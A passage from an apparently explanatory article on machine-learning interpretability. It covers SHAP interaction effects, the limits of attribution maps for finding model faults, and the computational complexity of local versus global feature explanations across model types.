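| (0, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The mean of the two inputs has the same main effects but no interaction, so the decomposition distinguishes two functions whose average SHAP values are identical.

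SHAP values compress this table by dividing each interaction equally among its members. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of x1 is its main effect of 0.25 plus half the interaction, or 0.375. At (1, 0), it is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. A scatter plot of SHAP values against x1 would therefore show a spread at x1 = 1, because the value there depends on x2. The spread would indicate that x1 interacts with another feature, but not which one.

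The full set of effects reproduces the model's output at every input, but it is very large. A model with 20 features has 20 main effects, 190 pairwise effects and 1,140 three-way effects, and more than a million terms in total. Each term is a function that has to be plotted or tabulated, not a single number. Stopping at pairs keeps the description readable, but it is accurate only if interactions among three or more features are small. When features are statistically dependent, the terms also depend on how the user fills in missing features, as SHAP values do.

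### Do many maps describe the model?

Even a perfect decomposition describes only the function a network computes. Networks A and B compute min in different ways, yet they have the same main effects and the same interaction. Finding the mechanism requires looking inside the network, for example with attribution patching.

A collection of maps is also limited to the inputs that someone has collected. If a particular symbol triggers bad behavior in a model but appears in no image in the dataset, averaging or clustering the maps will not reveal the problem. For images in the dataset, critics ask what the maps add to looking at which inputs produce which outputs. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine quality checks that depend on attribution maps, because the maps may mostly follow salience.

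Defenders can point to faults that people might have missed without attributions, such as the aeroplane padding. Sundararajan and colleagues also found a flaw in the architecture of the network for molecules after seeing that it gave several atoms identical attributions. Attributions can also guide repairs. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes Class Artifact Compensation, which modifies a trained model to reduce its reliance on an artifact that SpRAy has found.

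These cases give good reason to use maps to find possible faults. They don't show that the maps describe the model, because in the horse and aeroplane cases the researchers confirmed the fault by changing the images. Acting on a map without such a test can also do harm. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on balanced images gave the watermark high attribution but performed about equally well with and without it. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse, since it may use the watermark's pixels only to compensate for the watermark.

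### Whether global explanations cost more

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a global explanation does not always take more computation than a local one, even though averages and clusters are built from many local attributions. They studied models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and looked for sufficient sets of features, which guarantee a prediction when their values are fixed. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input.

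For min(x1, x2), fixing x1 at 0 guarantees an output of 0, so {x1} is the smallest sufficient set at (0, 1). At (0, 0), either feature alone is sufficient. Over all inputs, only the full set {x1, x2} is sufficient.

The difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient set depends on the type of model:

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
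| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. coNP contains questions where one counterexample proves that the answer is no. Most researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ is harder, because even checking a proposed solution can be difficult.

For decision trees and neural networks, the global problem is easier than the problem for a single input because it has only one minimal solution, the set of all features that can ever change the output. An algorithm can find this set by checking the features one at a time, in any order, and removing each one that never matters. For a neural network, this takes about one call to a verification tool per feature. A single input, however, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and an algorithm has to search among them for the smallest.

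The result is the opposite for linear classifiers, where explaining one input is easier than answering the global question. For one input, an algorithm can rank the features by how far each could move the score toward the other class, then fix them in order, starting with the largest, until the rest can't change the outcome. Globally, as in the earlier voting game, a feature matters only if some combination of the others brings the score close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the class, and no fast method is known for finding such a combination.

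The easier global answer also contains less information. A feature belongs to the global set even if it changes the output for only one input in a billion, so for a large network the set may include almost every feature. The global question is also not always easier. A user can check whether changing one yes-or-no feature would reverse a particular prediction with two forward passes through a neural network, but checking whether the change would reverse the prediction at every input is coNP-complete.

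Marzouk and colleagues found that averaging SHAP values is often little harder than computing them for a single input. For the tree models and linear regression whose local baseline and interventional values can be computed in polynomial time, the signed averages can be too. But average baseline SHAP remains hard to compute for the sigmoid and recurrent ReLU networks they studied, because a dataset may contain just one input, and the average is then the local value.

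Local and global explanations differ most in computational difficulty for conditional SHAP. Its local values can be #P-hard to compute when features are dependent, but its signed averages over the data are always zero, so they need no computation. A global explanation can therefore be harder or easier to compute than a local one, depending on the model, the question and how much detail the explanation keeps.
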